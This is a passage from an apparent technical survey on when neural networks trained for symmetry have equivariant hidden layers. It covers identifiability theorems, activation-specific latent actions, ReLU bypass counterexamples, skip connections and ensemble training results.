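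kᵢ(g)kᵢ(h)·fᵢ(x; θᵢ) = fᵢ(kᵢ₋₁(g)kᵢ₋₁(h)·x; θᵢ).

So the products kᵢ(g)kᵢ(h) satisfy all the equations that define kᵢ(gh). Only one sequence can satisfy them, so kᵢ(gh) = kᵢ(g)kᵢ(h), and setting ρᵢ(g) = kᵢ(g) completes the proof.

For a flip, this last step ensures that the latent action has order two, which Bökman and Kahl's argument about mirrored filters could not guarantee.

The permutation conjecture concerns two trained networks, which usually compute different functions, whereas the theorem compares two parameter settings for the same function and does not involve training. The theorem may therefore explain why VGG11s trained with an invariance loss merge so easily with their mirrored copies, which the conjecture could not explain. Such a network computes almost the same function as its mirrored copy, so identifiability would lead us to expect their channels to match. This explanation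 is incomplete because the theorem requires the two functions to be exactly equal, and because VGG11 uses ReLU, for which identifiability is only partly understood.

### Which latent actions each activation permits

The theorem places the latent action inside Kᵢ, so it matters how large Kᵢ is. In a fully connected network, this depends on the nonlinear function. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, define the intertwiner group of a nonlinear function σ as the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

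σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x.

In other words, applying A to the inputs of the nonlinear step has the same effect as applying B to its outputs. The next layer can then cancel B. The table gives their results, plus the Tanh result from Shahverdi and colleagues.

| Nonlinear function | Allowed matrices A | Resulting matrix B |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | Any invertible matrix | A |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Permutations with positive rescaling | A |
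| Sigmoid | Permutations | A |
| Tanh | Permutations with sign changes | A |
| Gaussian bump | Permutations with sign changes | The permutation without the signs |
| Power xᵈ | Permutations with any non-zero rescaling | A with each entry raised to the power d |

Bökman and Kahl give an elementary proof for ReLU. Suppose ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for all x. If x has −1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, the right side is zero, so A cannot have a negative entry in the corresponding column. If the −1 is replaced by 1, the left side is that column of A and the right side is the same column of B, so the two columns are equal. Suppose some row of A had two positive entries, say 1 and 2. For x = (−2, 1) in those positions and zeros elsewhere, that row gives zero on the left side but 2 on the right, because ReLU first turns (−2, 1) into (0, 1). Each row therefore has only one positive entry, and since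 A is invertible, so does each column.

Godfrey and colleagues tested what this means in practice on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied one layer's weights by a random matrix, froze the network up to that layer, and retrained the rest. A random permutation with positive rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random orthogonal matrix did, because the later layers could undo only the permutation and rescaling.

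They also stitched together separately trained networks, allowing the connecting layer only to permute and rescale channels. For most layers, this reduced accuracy by less than about 10%, though clearly by more than an unrestricted linear map did. Separately trained networks are therefore not simply reorderings of one another. This is not evidence against identifiability, which concerns only networks that compute the same function.

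For a finite group acting on a ReLU layer, we can always remove the rescaling. Applying the matrix of every group element to the vector (1, …, 1) and adding the results gives a vector s that has only positive entries and that the group leaves unchanged. If we divide each neuron's output by its entry in s and multiply its outgoing weights by the same entry, the latent action becomes a pure permutation. In the rescaled |x| network, s is (1, 1) + (2, ½) = (3, 1.5), so the first neuron's output is twice as large as it should be, and halving it restores the plain swap.

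A single Tanh neuron's output can change sign when the image is mirrored, whereas a ReLU network needs a pair of neurons to encode the same information. In small Tanh networks trained on CIFAR-10, Shahverdi and colleagues found filters whose mirrored copies had the opposite sign.

The table also implies that rotations of the plane must leave every neuron in a ReLU layer unchanged. Any rotation is a smaller rotation repeated n! times, and repeating any permutation of n neurons n! times restores the original order, so a rotation can only rescale neurons by positive factors. Five repetitions of a fifth of a turn must restore every neuron, so the fifth power of each factor is 1, and the only such positive number is 1. The same argument applies to every other fraction of a turn, and by continuity to all angles.

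So if a fully connected ReLU network meets the theorem's conditions for all rotations of the plane, each of its hidden neurons must be invariant. But a first-layer neuron that computes ReLU(w·x + b) from a point x in the plane is invariant only if w is zero, so the network must be constant. Exact latent actions under these conditions are therefore actions of finite groups, such as flips and quarter turns.

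### Why an inactive neuron matters

Shahverdi and colleagues summarise their result by saying that an equivariant network has an equivalent parameter choice with equivariant layers. They need this wording because of neurons that have no effect on the output. Their example has two inputs and two hidden neurons, with first-layer weights

W₁ = rows (1, 1) and (2, 3)

and output weights W₂ = (−2, 0). The network computes −2σ(x₁ + x₂), which does not change when we swap the inputs. The swap leaves the first neuron's weights alone but turns the second neuron's weights from (2, 3) into (3, 2). No neuron in the layer has these weights, even after rescaling, so the first layer is not equivariant under any of the known symmetries. The output is invariant only because it ignores the second neuron.

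The setting is not identifiable, because replacing the weights (2, 3) with any others leaves the function unchanged. If we replace them with (0, 0), the swap changes neither neuron, so the first layer becomes equivariant, with a latent action that does nothing.

Weak identifiability formalizes this repair. A submodel is a smaller network embedded in a larger one, where the larger network's extra neurons have zero weights or duplicate other neurons. A parameter setting is weakly identifiable if it comes from a submodel in which it is identifiable. The repaired network is weakly identifiable because it is the one-neuron network −2σ(x₁ + x₂) plus a neuron with zero weights. The original is not, because its unused neuron still has incoming weights. The proof works within the submodel, then extends the latent action to the full network.

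Duplicate neurons can cause a similar problem. Suppose we split the first neuron of the |x| network into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight. The features for the input 3 are then (3, 3, 0) and those for −3 are (0, 0, 3), which no permutation with rescaling can exchange. We can again get an equivalent network with equivariant layers by giving one copy the full outgoing weight and setting the other copy's weights to zero.

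In practice, weight decay does part of this repair automatically. It shrinks any weight that doesn't affect the loss, so the incoming weights of an unused neuron tend towards zero.

### Where identifiability is known to hold

The theorem's usefulness depends on which networks satisfy its second assumption. Shahverdi and colleagues conjecture that for a broad class of nonlinear functions, every function computed by a fully connected network has at least one weakly identifiable parameter setting. The table summarises the established results.

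| Network | Known symmetries of a hidden layer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Tanh | Permutations and sign changes | Proved |
| Fully connected, a large family of sigmoid-like functions | Permutations | Proved |
| Fully connected, power xᵐ with m large relative to the widths | Permutations and non-zero rescaling | Proved |
| Fully connected, linear, equal hidden widths | Any invertible matrix | Proved |
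| One hidden ReLU layer | Permutations and sign changes, after rewriting the network | Proved |
| Deep ReLU | Permutations and positive rescaling | Partial: true for some parameter settings, false for others |
| Convolutional, polynomial | Depends on the architecture | Partial |
| Single-head linear attention | Any invertible matrix | Proved |
| Deep softmax attention | Permutations of heads, with any invertible matrix within each head | Conjectural |

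The result for Tanh goes back to Héctor Sussmann in 1992. In attention networks, the features are the outputs of the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step. One can reorder the heads, as with neurons. One can also mix the numbers within a head by any invertible matrix, because the next layer begins with a linear step that can undo the mixing. An attention layer therefore permits many more latent actions than a ReLU layer of the same size.

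Flipping an image also rearranges the patches that a transformer receives. Attention treats all rearrangements of its inputs alike, so transformers usually add a learned code for each position. Shahverdi and colleagues point out that if such a model is identifiable and equivariant to a rearrangement of patches, its position codes must be equivariant too.

Their attention model has no skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Skip connections give a network more ways to compute the same function. They also tie layers together. Godfrey and colleagues note that layers joined by skip connections must all use the same matrix for a hidden symmetry to cancel. ResNets and almost all transformers have skip connections, so the theorem does not yet cover most large networks. Shahverdi and colleagues overstate the result when they write that equivariant layers are the only possible way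 to construct an equivariant network, because this is true only where identifiability holds.

### The partial results for ReLU

ReLU is the most important unsettled case, because most experiments on learned equivariance used it. The strongest result is in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026), which proves that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, the network has an open set of identifiable parameter settings. "Open" means that any setting in the set stays in it after a sufficiently small change to the weights. Earlier theorems required widths that never increase from layer to layer, or hidden layers at least as wide as the input.

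Their proof reconstructs the network from the creases in its function. With two inputs, a first-layer neuron switches on or off across a straight line, and the slope of the output usually changes there. A second-layer neuron also switches across a line, but this line bends where it crosses a first-layer line, because the first-layer output it depends on changes slope there. The bends therefore show which neuron comes earlier. The method works if the creases of neighbouring layers cross and later layers don't hide them. A later layer hides creases where all its neurons are switched off.

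The "most" in the title refers to architectures. Grillo and Montúfar do not show that most parameter settings of a given architecture are identifiable, or that training leads to one that is. Equivariant settings satisfy equations such as −W₁ = PW₁, so they form a thin subset of all settings, like a line in a plane, and an open set of identifiable settings can miss them entirely. The |x| network lies outside their theorem because it has only one input, and its two neurons switch at the same point, which their construction rules out. It is still identifiable, so their conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

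Grillo and Montúfar also prove a negative result. In networks with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer and at least four in the last hidden layer, there is another open set of settings that are not identifiable, even though no smaller network of the same depth computes the same function. The construction uses two neurons u and v that are active for every input, so that ReLU never changes them. If an output uses 3u + 5v, we can replace u by u + 0.1v and change the output weights to 3 and 4.7, since

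3(u + 0.1v) + 4.7v = 3u + 5v.

This change is neither a permutation nor a rescaling. If a second output combines u and v in a different proportion, we can adjust it in the same way, but we can no longer merge the two neurons into one.

This refutes the conjecture of Shahverdi and colleagues for deep ReLU networks if the known symmetries are only permutations and positive rescalings. No smaller network computes the function, so the setting cannot be identifiable in a submodel either. Shahverdi and colleagues anticipated that ReLU might need larger symmetry groups, because the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x lets a network bypass the nonlinearity. The refutation means that the theorem cannot rule out non-equivariant layers for every equivariant ReLU network, but it does not show that such layers can occur.

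Some results establish only local identifiability, which rules out other settings close to the original one. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) gives conditions under which a finite set of inputs is enough to establish local identifiability for a deep ReLU network. For one hidden layer, it gives necessary and sufficient conditions. Using a finite set of inputs is closer to practice, where a network may be equivariant only on realistic data. But local identifiability is too weak for the proof, which compares θ with a setting that can be far away, as −W₁ is from W₁.

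### Earlier theorems

Several earlier theorems reached similar conclusions under narrower conditions. In 2018, Risi Kondor and Shubhendu Trivedi proved that every invariant deep network is a group-convolutional network if each of its layers is equivariant before the nonlinear step. They determined the form of equivariant layers but assumed that the layers are equivariant. *A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks* (Agrawal and Ostrowski, 2022) explains that the result was only conjectured to hold without this assumption.

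Agrawal and Ostrowski dropped that assumption for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a single output and invariance to a finite group of orthogonal matrices. They first rewrite the network in a canonical form,

f(x) = aᵀReLU(Wx + b) + cᵀx + d,

in which no two neurons switch on the same line (or hyperplane, in higher dimensions). The form is unique except that one can reorder the neurons or reverse their signs. Reversing a sign is possible because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, and the linear term cᵀx can absorb the extra z. If f is invariant, transforming the input must therefore permute the neurons and possibly change some of their signs, so that ρ(g)W = Wg for a signed permutation ρ(g).

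In this form, |x| becomes 2ReLU(x) − x, which uses a single neuron. Negating x reverses the sign of the neuron's input, and the linear term compensates for the change in the neuron's output. The type of latent action therefore depends on how we write the network as well as on what it computes. For |x|, it is a sign change in this form and a swap in the other.

In 2024, Giovanni Marchetti and colleagues applied a similar argument to the first layer of networks in which the only symmetry of a hidden neuron is multiplication by a number. This leads to Fourier features. If the input is a ring of n values, a shift by one position can only multiply each neuron's response by some number c. The neuron's weights must then satisfy w(j + 1) = c·w(j), so w(j) = cʲw(0). Since n shifts restore the input, cⁿ must be 1. The solutions are the complex waves of Fourier analysis.

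Bökman and Kahl proved a result for two-layer ReLU networks that does not mention identifiability. Let f(x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x), where both matrices are square and invertible, and suppose f is equivariant. Writing y for W₁x turns the equivariance condition into

ReLU(W₁ρ₀(g)W₁⁻¹y) = W₂⁻¹ρ₂(g)W₂ReLU(y) for every y.

This equation defines ReLU's intertwiner group, so the two matrix products must be the same permutation with positive rescaling, which is the latent action.

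Requiring both matrices to be invertible excludes the |x| network, which has one input and two hidden neurons, and restricts the possible symmetries to a few. With two inputs and two hidden neurons, every permutation with positive rescaling has real eigenvalues, whereas a quarter turn of the plane has eigenvalues i and −i, so no network of this form can be equivariant to quarter turns. Four hidden neurons that respond in four directions can encode the turn as a permutation, but then the weight matrices are not square, so they cannot be invertible.

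### Which latent action, and whether training finds it

The theorem guarantees that a latent action exists but doesn't specify which one. A flip acting on 64 channels could swap any number of pairs from 0 to 32 and leave the rest in place, which gives 33 possibilities, ignoring the order of the channels. If the parameters are identifiable, the function determines which of these occurs, because all the parameter settings that compute it are related by reordering and rescaling. But many different functions can solve the same task. The networks trained on S₅, for instance, learned different irreducible representations in different runs. Which latent action works best for a given task is an open question, according to Shahverdi and colleagues.

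Trained networks are only approximately equivariant, and the theorem provides no bound on how far their layers can be from equivariance. A small change to the example with the unused neuron shows that such a bound could not treat all neurons alike. If the second output weight is 0.001 instead of 0, the network computes

−2σ(x₁ + x₂) + 0.001σ(2x₁ + 3x₂).

Swapping the inputs hardly changes the output. But the second neuron now affects the output, so setting its incoming weights to zero would change the function, and it still has no partner with the weights (3, 2). A nearly equivariant network can therefore contain neurons that are far from equivariant, as long as they have little influence on the output. An approximate version of the theorem would have to weight each neuron by its influence.

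The theorem assumes that the whole network is equivariant. It does not explain why training on symmetric or augmented data should produce an equivariant function. If several unrelated parameter settings produce the same function and only some of them have equivariant layers, the theorem also gives no reason to expect training to find one of those.

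## When an equivariant network has non-equivariant layers

An equivariant network can have non-equivariant layers. Unused neurons can cause this, and removing them then makes the layers equivariant without changing the function. But some equivariant ReLU networks cannot be rewritten to make their layers equivariant without adding neurons, and three hidden neurons are enough for this to happen.

### Neurons that bypass the nonlinear step

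The reason is the identity

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

If x is positive, the first term is x and the second is zero. If x is negative, the first term is zero and subtracting the second gives x. Two neurons with opposite weights can therefore carry a signal through the nonlinear step unchanged. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal random number is less than x. Since Φ(x) and Φ(−x) add up to 1, GELU satisfies the same identity:

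GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = xΦ(x) + xΦ(−x) = x.

A network can thus reverse the sign inside a ReLU, provided that something else makes up for the missing x. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example in which three neurons make up for one another. Without its biases and its constant term, the function is

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂).

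Negating both inputs reverses the sign inside every ReLU. Since ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, each term decreases by the quantity originally inside it. Those three quantities, x₁ + x₂, −x₁ and −x₂, sum to zero, so f(−x) = f(x) for every input.

The output is exactly invariant, but the hidden features do not transform consistently. The inputs (2, 0) and (1, 1) and their negatives all give an output of 2. The two inputs have the same features, (2, 0, 0), but their negatives have different features, (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). So no map, linear or not, can compute the features of a negated input from those of the original.

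Choosing three other neurons doesn't help. The function has creases along three lines, and each crease needs its own neuron. Apart from reordering and rescaling, the only other solution reverses all three signs and has the same defect. If we add the three sign-reversed neurons and halve all the output weights, we get a six-neuron network in which negation swaps the neurons in pairs. So the cautious claim fails at a fixed width, but this function has a larger network with equivariant layers. In the three-neuron network, negation reverses the signs of all three values before the ReLU, which is one of the signed permutations that Agrawal and Ostrowski allow in their canonical form.

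Ramakrishnan proves that in networks with one hidden layer, the bypass identity is the only source of ambiguity beyond the immediate ones, such as reordering and rescaling neurons. He also proves that a tiny change to the weights can always remove this extra ambiguity, which suggests that it is rare among networks in general. It may not be rare among equivariant networks, because in the example, any change that stops the three quantities from cancelling also destroys the invariance.

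Deeper networks can bypass ReLU without using opposite pairs. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a neuron in the next layer with only positive weights is always active and behaves linearly, like the always-active neurons in the construction of Grillo and Montúfar. Suppose the two features h₁ and h₂ of the |x| network feed the neurons u = 2h₁ + h₂ and v = h₁ + h₂. Negating x swaps h₁ and h₂, so v stays the same and u becomes h₁ + 2h₂, which equals 3v − u. The latent action on u and v is therefore linear but not a permutation. Fitting a linear map would reveal this action, which a search for matching neurons would miss.

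Checking each layer of a deep ReLU network separately is not enough to establish that the network is identifiable, because the layers interact. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that identifiability can depend on which values the earlier layers produce and where the later layers are nonlinear.

### Evidence of bypassing in trained networks

Shahverdi and colleagues looked for bypassing in small fully connected networks trained on random CIFAR-10 crops resized to 14 × 14 pixels. Each network had four linear layers, with 64 neurons in the first hidden layer and 256 in the later ones. The first activation was Tanh or GELU, and the rest were GELU. The choice of first activation matters because Tanh(x) − Tanh(−x) is 2Tanh(x), so a pair of Tanh neurons cannot restore x.

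Some of the networks were autoencoders and others were classifiers, and all were trained with mirrored copies of the images. For the second half of training, an added loss penalised departures from end-to-end equivariance to left-right mirroring. Training also used very strong weight decay to make the filters easier to recognise.

In the Tanh networks, most first-layer filters were either symmetric or paired with their mirror image, sometimes with the opposite sign. Mirroring the input therefore swaps neurons and reverses some signs, which are the latent actions that Tanh permits. In the GELU networks, many filters were instead paired with their unmirrored negative. These pairs were especially common in the autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input and so benefits from passing signals through unchanged.

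Paired filters also occur in larger networks. Agrawal and Ostrowski (2023) recall in *Densely Connected G-invariant Deep Neural Networks with Signed Permutation Representations* that an earlier observation of paired filters in convolutional networks led to CReLU, an activation function that applies ReLU to both x and −x.

Shahverdi and colleagues then fitted linear maps from the features of an image to those of its mirror image. They used 100,000 images of random noise to fit the maps and another 100,000 to test them. The table gives the median error relative to the size of the features.

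| Features | Mirroring | Autoencoder, Tanh | Autoencoder, GELU | Classifier, Tanh | Classifier, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first nonlinear step | Left-right | 0.029 | 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.19 |
| After first nonlinear step | Up-down | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| After second linear layer | Left-right | 0.022 | 0.11 | 0.054 | 0.064 |
| After second linear layer | Up-down | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

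The bypass identity explains why the GELU errors fall so much after the second linear layer. A pair of opposite neurons produces GELU(z) and GELU(−z). Their difference is z, a linear function of the image, and their sum is a smooth version of |z|. A linear map may be able to predict z for the mirrored image from the other pairs, but it generally cannot predict |z|. If the next layer uses mainly the differences, its outputs are much easier to predict than its inputs.

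The networks were not trained to be equivariant to up-down mirroring, so the up-down errors serve as a control. In the GELU autoencoder, the first hidden layer's error is almost as high for left-right mirroring (0.40) as for up-down mirroring (0.49), so training had little effect on the equivariance of these features. The GELU classifier's errors are 0.19 and 0.56, so its first layer is clearly more equivariant to left-right mirroring. The Tanh autoencoder has fairly low error even for up-down mirroring, probably because reproducing an image is a task that is equivariant to any mirroring.

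This is good evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from a few small networks. Without an identity baseline, a low error could be partly due to features that hardly respond to mirroring. Measuring the sums and differences of paired neurons separately would test the explanation more directly. If the explanation is right, the linear structure in these networks survives bypassing but is hidden until the next linear layer.

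In another autoencoder, Shahverdi and colleagues replaced the first linear layer with an attention layer whose eight heads each spread their attention over the patches of the image. When they mirrored the image, the attention patterns of most heads were approximately mirrored too, but the first and fifth heads also exchanged patterns. The theorem permits latent actions that swap heads, so this result is consistent with it, but the evidence is qualitative and comes from only a few images.

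### Too few neurons

Equivariant layers can also be a poor choice for an equivariant task, if the network is small enough. Bryn Elesedy and Sheheryar Zaidi had asked whether a network without equivariant layers can ever do better on such a task, and Bökman and Kahl answer yes with a network that has a single hidden neuron,

f(x) = w₂ReLU(w₁x).

The target is |x|, and positive and negative inputs are equally common. In an equivariant layer with a single ReLU neuron, negating the input can only multiply the neuron's output by a positive factor. Negating twice must change nothing, so that factor is 1 and the neuron is invariant. Its input weight w₁ must then equal −w₁, so w₁ is zero and the network outputs zero for every input. Without the equivariance constraint, the network can compute ReLU(x), which is correct for positive inputs and zero for negative ones, so its average error is half as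 large.

The advantage remains when the networks have biases. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, an equivariant network can output the constant ½, which has an average error of ¼, but the function ⅓ + ReLU(x − ⅓) has an average error of ⅙.

These better networks refute the argument that training on a symmetric task must favour equivariant layers because such layers solve it best. They are not counterexamples to either claim about equivariant networks, because they are not equivariant from input to output. Adding a second neuron removes the conflict here, since two neurons can compute |x| exactly. It is unclear whether ordinary networks are ever this short of neurons. In the experiments of Bruintjes and colleagues, hidden layers were more shift-equivariant in the narrower networks, although convolution makes that symmetry unusually easy to achieve.

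### Invariance that holds only on the data

A network may also be invariant on every image it is given in practice without being invariant in general. Bökman and Kahl describe a classifier for two kinds of images. Each image of one kind contains the shape < and its mirror image >, and each image of the other contains a different shape in both orientations. The classifier applies a single filter and a ReLU, then averages over all positions.

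A filter that detects only < is enough. Mirroring an image swaps its < and >, so the average response stays the same. If the layers had to be equivariant, the single filter would have to be symmetric and would match neither shape as well. But the invariance depends on the data, because an image that contained only a > would get a different response than its mirror image.

Bökman and Kahl suggest that textures may create this situation in real photographs. Image classifiers rely heavily on textures, and one photograph can show the same texture in many orientations, as with the folds in an elephant's skin. A network with a limited number of filters might therefore do better by detecting several textures in one orientation each than a single texture in every orientation. This could also explain why the self-supervised ResNet50s had low invariance errors but were hard to merge with their mirror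 images. Nobody has tested that explanation, but one could measure the networks' invariance on noise, or on images in which each shape occurs in only one orientation.

Experiments with rotated digits show how much learned invariance can depend on the data. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary five-layer fully connected ReLU networks with versions that had the rotation symmetry built into the first layer. They trained both kinds on the digits 0 to 8, randomly rotated by multiples of 90 degrees.

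| Network | Accuracy | Logit invariance error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry built in | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary, with invariance loss | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Logits are the raw class scores, and their invariance error is based on the squared distance between the scores for a digit and those for its rotated copy. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influence a prediction. To compute the saliency similarity, Moskalev and colleagues took the map for the rotated digit, turned it back, and compared it with the map for the original. The ordinary network is almost as accurate as the network with built-in symmetry, but its scores and the pixels it relies on change greatly when the digit is rotated.

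Moskalev and colleagues conclude that the ordinary network learns separate features for each orientation. That alone does not rule out equivariant layers, since InceptionV1's rotated curve detectors are also separate features. The saliency maps are more informative, because if rotating any input left the output unchanged, each pixel's influence would rotate with the image. The maps' low similarity therefore shows that the function is not invariant. The network does not meet the theorem's first assumption, so it cannot be a counterexample.

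The invariance loss restores the invariance, but accuracy falls by six percentage points. Moskalev and colleagues strengthened the loss until the similarity reached 0.95, so that value is not a finding. Part of the improvement comes from a general drop in sensitivity. Networks trained with an invariance loss responded considerably less to small input changes of any kind, which would also reduce their response to rotation.

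Moskalev and colleagues then gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing. The invariance the network had learned from augmentation alone deteriorated rapidly, even after a slight change to the images. The error stayed low with an invariance loss or built-in symmetry.

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports a similar failure. Fully connected networks trained on rotated digits gave less consistent outputs for rotated pictures of clothing, and those trained on rotated clothing gave less consistent outputs for rotated digits. The size of the gap depended on the training dataset. One suggested explanation is that learned invariance can interpolate between training images but extends poorly beyond them. However, Kvinge and colleagues found that the invariance their convolutional networks learned from augmentation carried over mildly to other kinds of images.

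This narrows the general claim without refuting it. The theorem does not cover a network that is invariant only on familiar images. One has to test the invariance on unfamiliar images as well to find out whether the theorem applies even approximately.

### Skip connections

Skip connections do produce counterexamples to the simple claim. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to its input:

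f_l(x) = σ(W_l f_{l−1}(x) + b_l) + f_{l−1}(x).

Suppose a two-layer network has inputs x₁ and x₂ and the activation σ(z) = z². The first layer keeps x₁ and maps x₂ to x₂ + x₂². The second layer keeps the second value and maps x₁ to x₁ + x₁². The network's outputs are x₁ + x₁² and x₂ + x₂², so swapping the inputs swaps the outputs. But the first layer's features are x₁ and x₂ + x₂², and after the swap they are x₂ and x₁ + x₁². No linear map can produce x₂ from x₁ and x₂ + x₂², so these features have no linear latent action.

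If one layer transforms both inputs and the other does nothing, the network computes the same function with equivariant layers and the same number of neurons. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) gives a more general version of this example, which shows that computation can move from one layer to another if some rows of the weight matrices are zero. The same construction works with ReLU in place of the square.

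Dahlgren and colleagues also prove that such freedom is rare. For almost every polynomial activation of degree five or more, almost every setting of the weights is the only one that computes its function. Even reordering the neurons would change the function, because their values would no longer line up with the values that the skip connection adds to them.

They do not discuss equivariance, but their theorem fits the argument of Shahverdi and colleagues. Suppose the symmetry reorders the inputs and the outputs by the same permutation matrix P, so that f(Px) = Pf(x). Now replace every W_l by P⁻¹W_lP and every b_l by P⁻¹b_l. Since permutations pass through the activation, the new network computes P⁻¹f(Px), which equals f(x). If only one setting computes f, the weights cannot have changed, so

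W_lP = PW_l and Pb_l = b_l

for every layer. Every layer is therefore equivariant, and its latent action is the permutation P itself. Without skip connections, the latent action could have been different in each layer.

The uniqueness result of Dahlgren and colleagues holds for almost every parameter setting, including some equivariant ones, even though those are rare. For example, identity matrices with zero biases meet the paper's explicit conditions for uniqueness and commute with every permutation. The restricted architecture is a larger limitation. All layers have the same width, the activations are polynomials, and each skip connection spans a single weight matrix. The blocks of a standard ResNet contain several matrices, and one can still reorder the neurons between them without changing the network's output.

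A skip connection can also create a linear latent action where there would otherwise be none. In the canonical form of |x|, 2ReLU(x) − x, the linear term acts as a skip connection. The neuron's output alone is not enough to predict its value after negation, but the output and x together transform linearly:

(ReLU(x), x) → (ReLU(x) − x, −x).

Applying the map twice restores both values. Agrawal and Ostrowski build deep invariant networks on this principle, with skip connections between all layers. In such a network, the larger matrix that combines a weight matrix with all the skip connections into the same layer must be equivariant, but the weight matrix itself need not be. Someone who tested one weight matrix at a time could therefore miss the symmetry.

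These networks are designed, not trained from an unconstrained start, so they show what is possible rather than what usually happens. In practice, skip connections do not prevent mirrored filters. The ResNet50 that Bökman and Kahl trained with an invariance loss on images 225 pixels wide has skip connections throughout, and merging it with its mirror image barely reduced its accuracy.

### Symmetries that a layer cannot absorb

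The theorem's proof requires that a layer can absorb a group action into its weights, which the linear layer in Deep Sets can't always do. In the simplest case, this layer computes axᵢ + bΣⱼxⱼ for each element xᵢ, with the same two numbers a and b for every element. Negating all the elements has the same effect as replacing a and b by −a and −b, so the layer can absorb this transformation. Negating only the first element would require a different weight for that element, which the layer doesn't have.

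Shahverdi and colleagues say that their proof does not apply in such cases, which include some networks for graphs. They give no example of an equivariant Deep Sets network with non-equivariant layers, so they neither prove nor refute the general claim. Deep Sets layers are equivariant to reordering by design, so the gap concerns only symmetries beyond reordering.

The theorem does predict that position codes in an identifiable transformer must share the model's symmetry. For a given rearrangement of the patches, one fixed matrix must turn the code of every patch into the code of the patch that takes its place. This narrows the ways a transformer can be equivariant and gives researchers something to measure. The attention experiment on CIFAR-10 used learned position codes, but Shahverdi and colleagues report only the attention patterns. If learned codes did not fit the prediction, the result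 would be hard to interpret, because identifiability is still only a conjecture for deep softmax attention.

### Networks that are only approximately equivariant

Every trained network without built-in symmetry is at best approximately equivariant, and so are many networks that have the symmetry built in. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, studied convolutional networks designed to be equivariant to quarter turns. They proved that when a layer moves a window of width k across an image of width i in steps of s pixels, it is exactly equivariant only if i − k is divisible by s. With a 3-pixel window and 2-pixel steps, an image 33 pixels wide meets this condition but one 32 pixels wide does not.

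Changing the image size by one pixel can affect whether a network's output is invariant to rotation. A small network of this kind was trained to tell an image from its rotated copy, which is impossible if the output is invariant. The network failed at 33 pixels but distinguished the two images perfectly at 32.

Training can increase a network's equivariance error even when breaking the symmetry should not help with the task. In a ResNet18 with built-in quarter-turn symmetry, trained to classify ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide, the equivariance error of the last stage rose above its value at random initialisation. Photographs have a preferred orientation, which the network may have benefited from detecting, but the error in the last stage also grew on microscope images of tissue, which should have none. Edixhoven and colleagues did not divide the error by the size of the features, so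 some of the increase could come from larger features.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes exact equivariance, but it limits what we can conclude from the theorem about trained networks. A network's output can be almost perfectly equivariant even when a neuron has no partner, like the one with an output weight of 0.001, so researchers have to measure the equivariance of each layer separately.

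## What training theory says about reaching equivariant solutions

The identifiability theorem assumes the network is already equivariant from input to output. It does not show whether training on symmetric data produces such a network. Proofs about training concern three objects: the average output of many separately trained networks, the output of one network, and the layers of one network. The average is the easiest to analyse, but we learn the least from it about hidden features.

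A one-weight version of the earlier single-neuron network shows why. Let f(x) = ReLU(wx), and train it to output |x| on the inputs 1 and −1, a data set that is symmetric under negation. If w starts out positive, the network outputs zero for −1 whatever the exact value of w, so gradient descent can only improve the output for 1, and it moves w to 1. The result is ReLU(x). If w starts out negative, the result is ReLU(−x). Neither function is invariant. But if both signs are equally likely at the start, the average over many runs is

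½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(−x) = ½|x|,

which is exactly invariant, although only half as large as it should be.

### Why the average of many networks is equivariant

Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, prove that this happens in general. Write Φ_A for a network with weights A, and choose a latent action for each hidden layer. The group then also acts on the weights. It replaces each weight matrix Wᵢ by ρᵢ(g)Wᵢρᵢ₋₁(g)⁻¹, and we can call the result gA. If the nonlinear steps respect the latent actions, then

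Φ_A(gx) = gΦ_{g⁻¹A}(x).

Transforming the input therefore has the same effect as changing the weights and transforming the output. In the example, negating x has the same effect as negating w.

With full augmentation, A and gA have the same training loss. As in Bökman and Kahl's argument about mirrored filters, if one run starts from A₀ and reaches A_t after t steps, a run that starts from gA₀ therefore reaches gA_t. If A₀ and gA₀ are equally likely, then so are A_t and gA_t, and averaging the formula over all runs gives

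E[Φ_{A_t}(gx)] = gE[Φ_{A_t}(x)].

The average is therefore equivariant at every step from initialization onward, and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. The proof covers networks of any width and SGD with randomly chosen transformations, though in the SGD case the correspondence holds for the probabilities of the runs rather than for individual runs.

The theorem requires the initial weights to have a symmetric distribution, as the usual independent Gaussian weights do, and the architecture to allow gA whenever it allows A. Fully connected networks meet the second condition. Convolutional networks with square filters also meet it if the symmetry is a quarter turn, because the turned filter covers the same square. A filter that covers some corners of the square but not others violates it.

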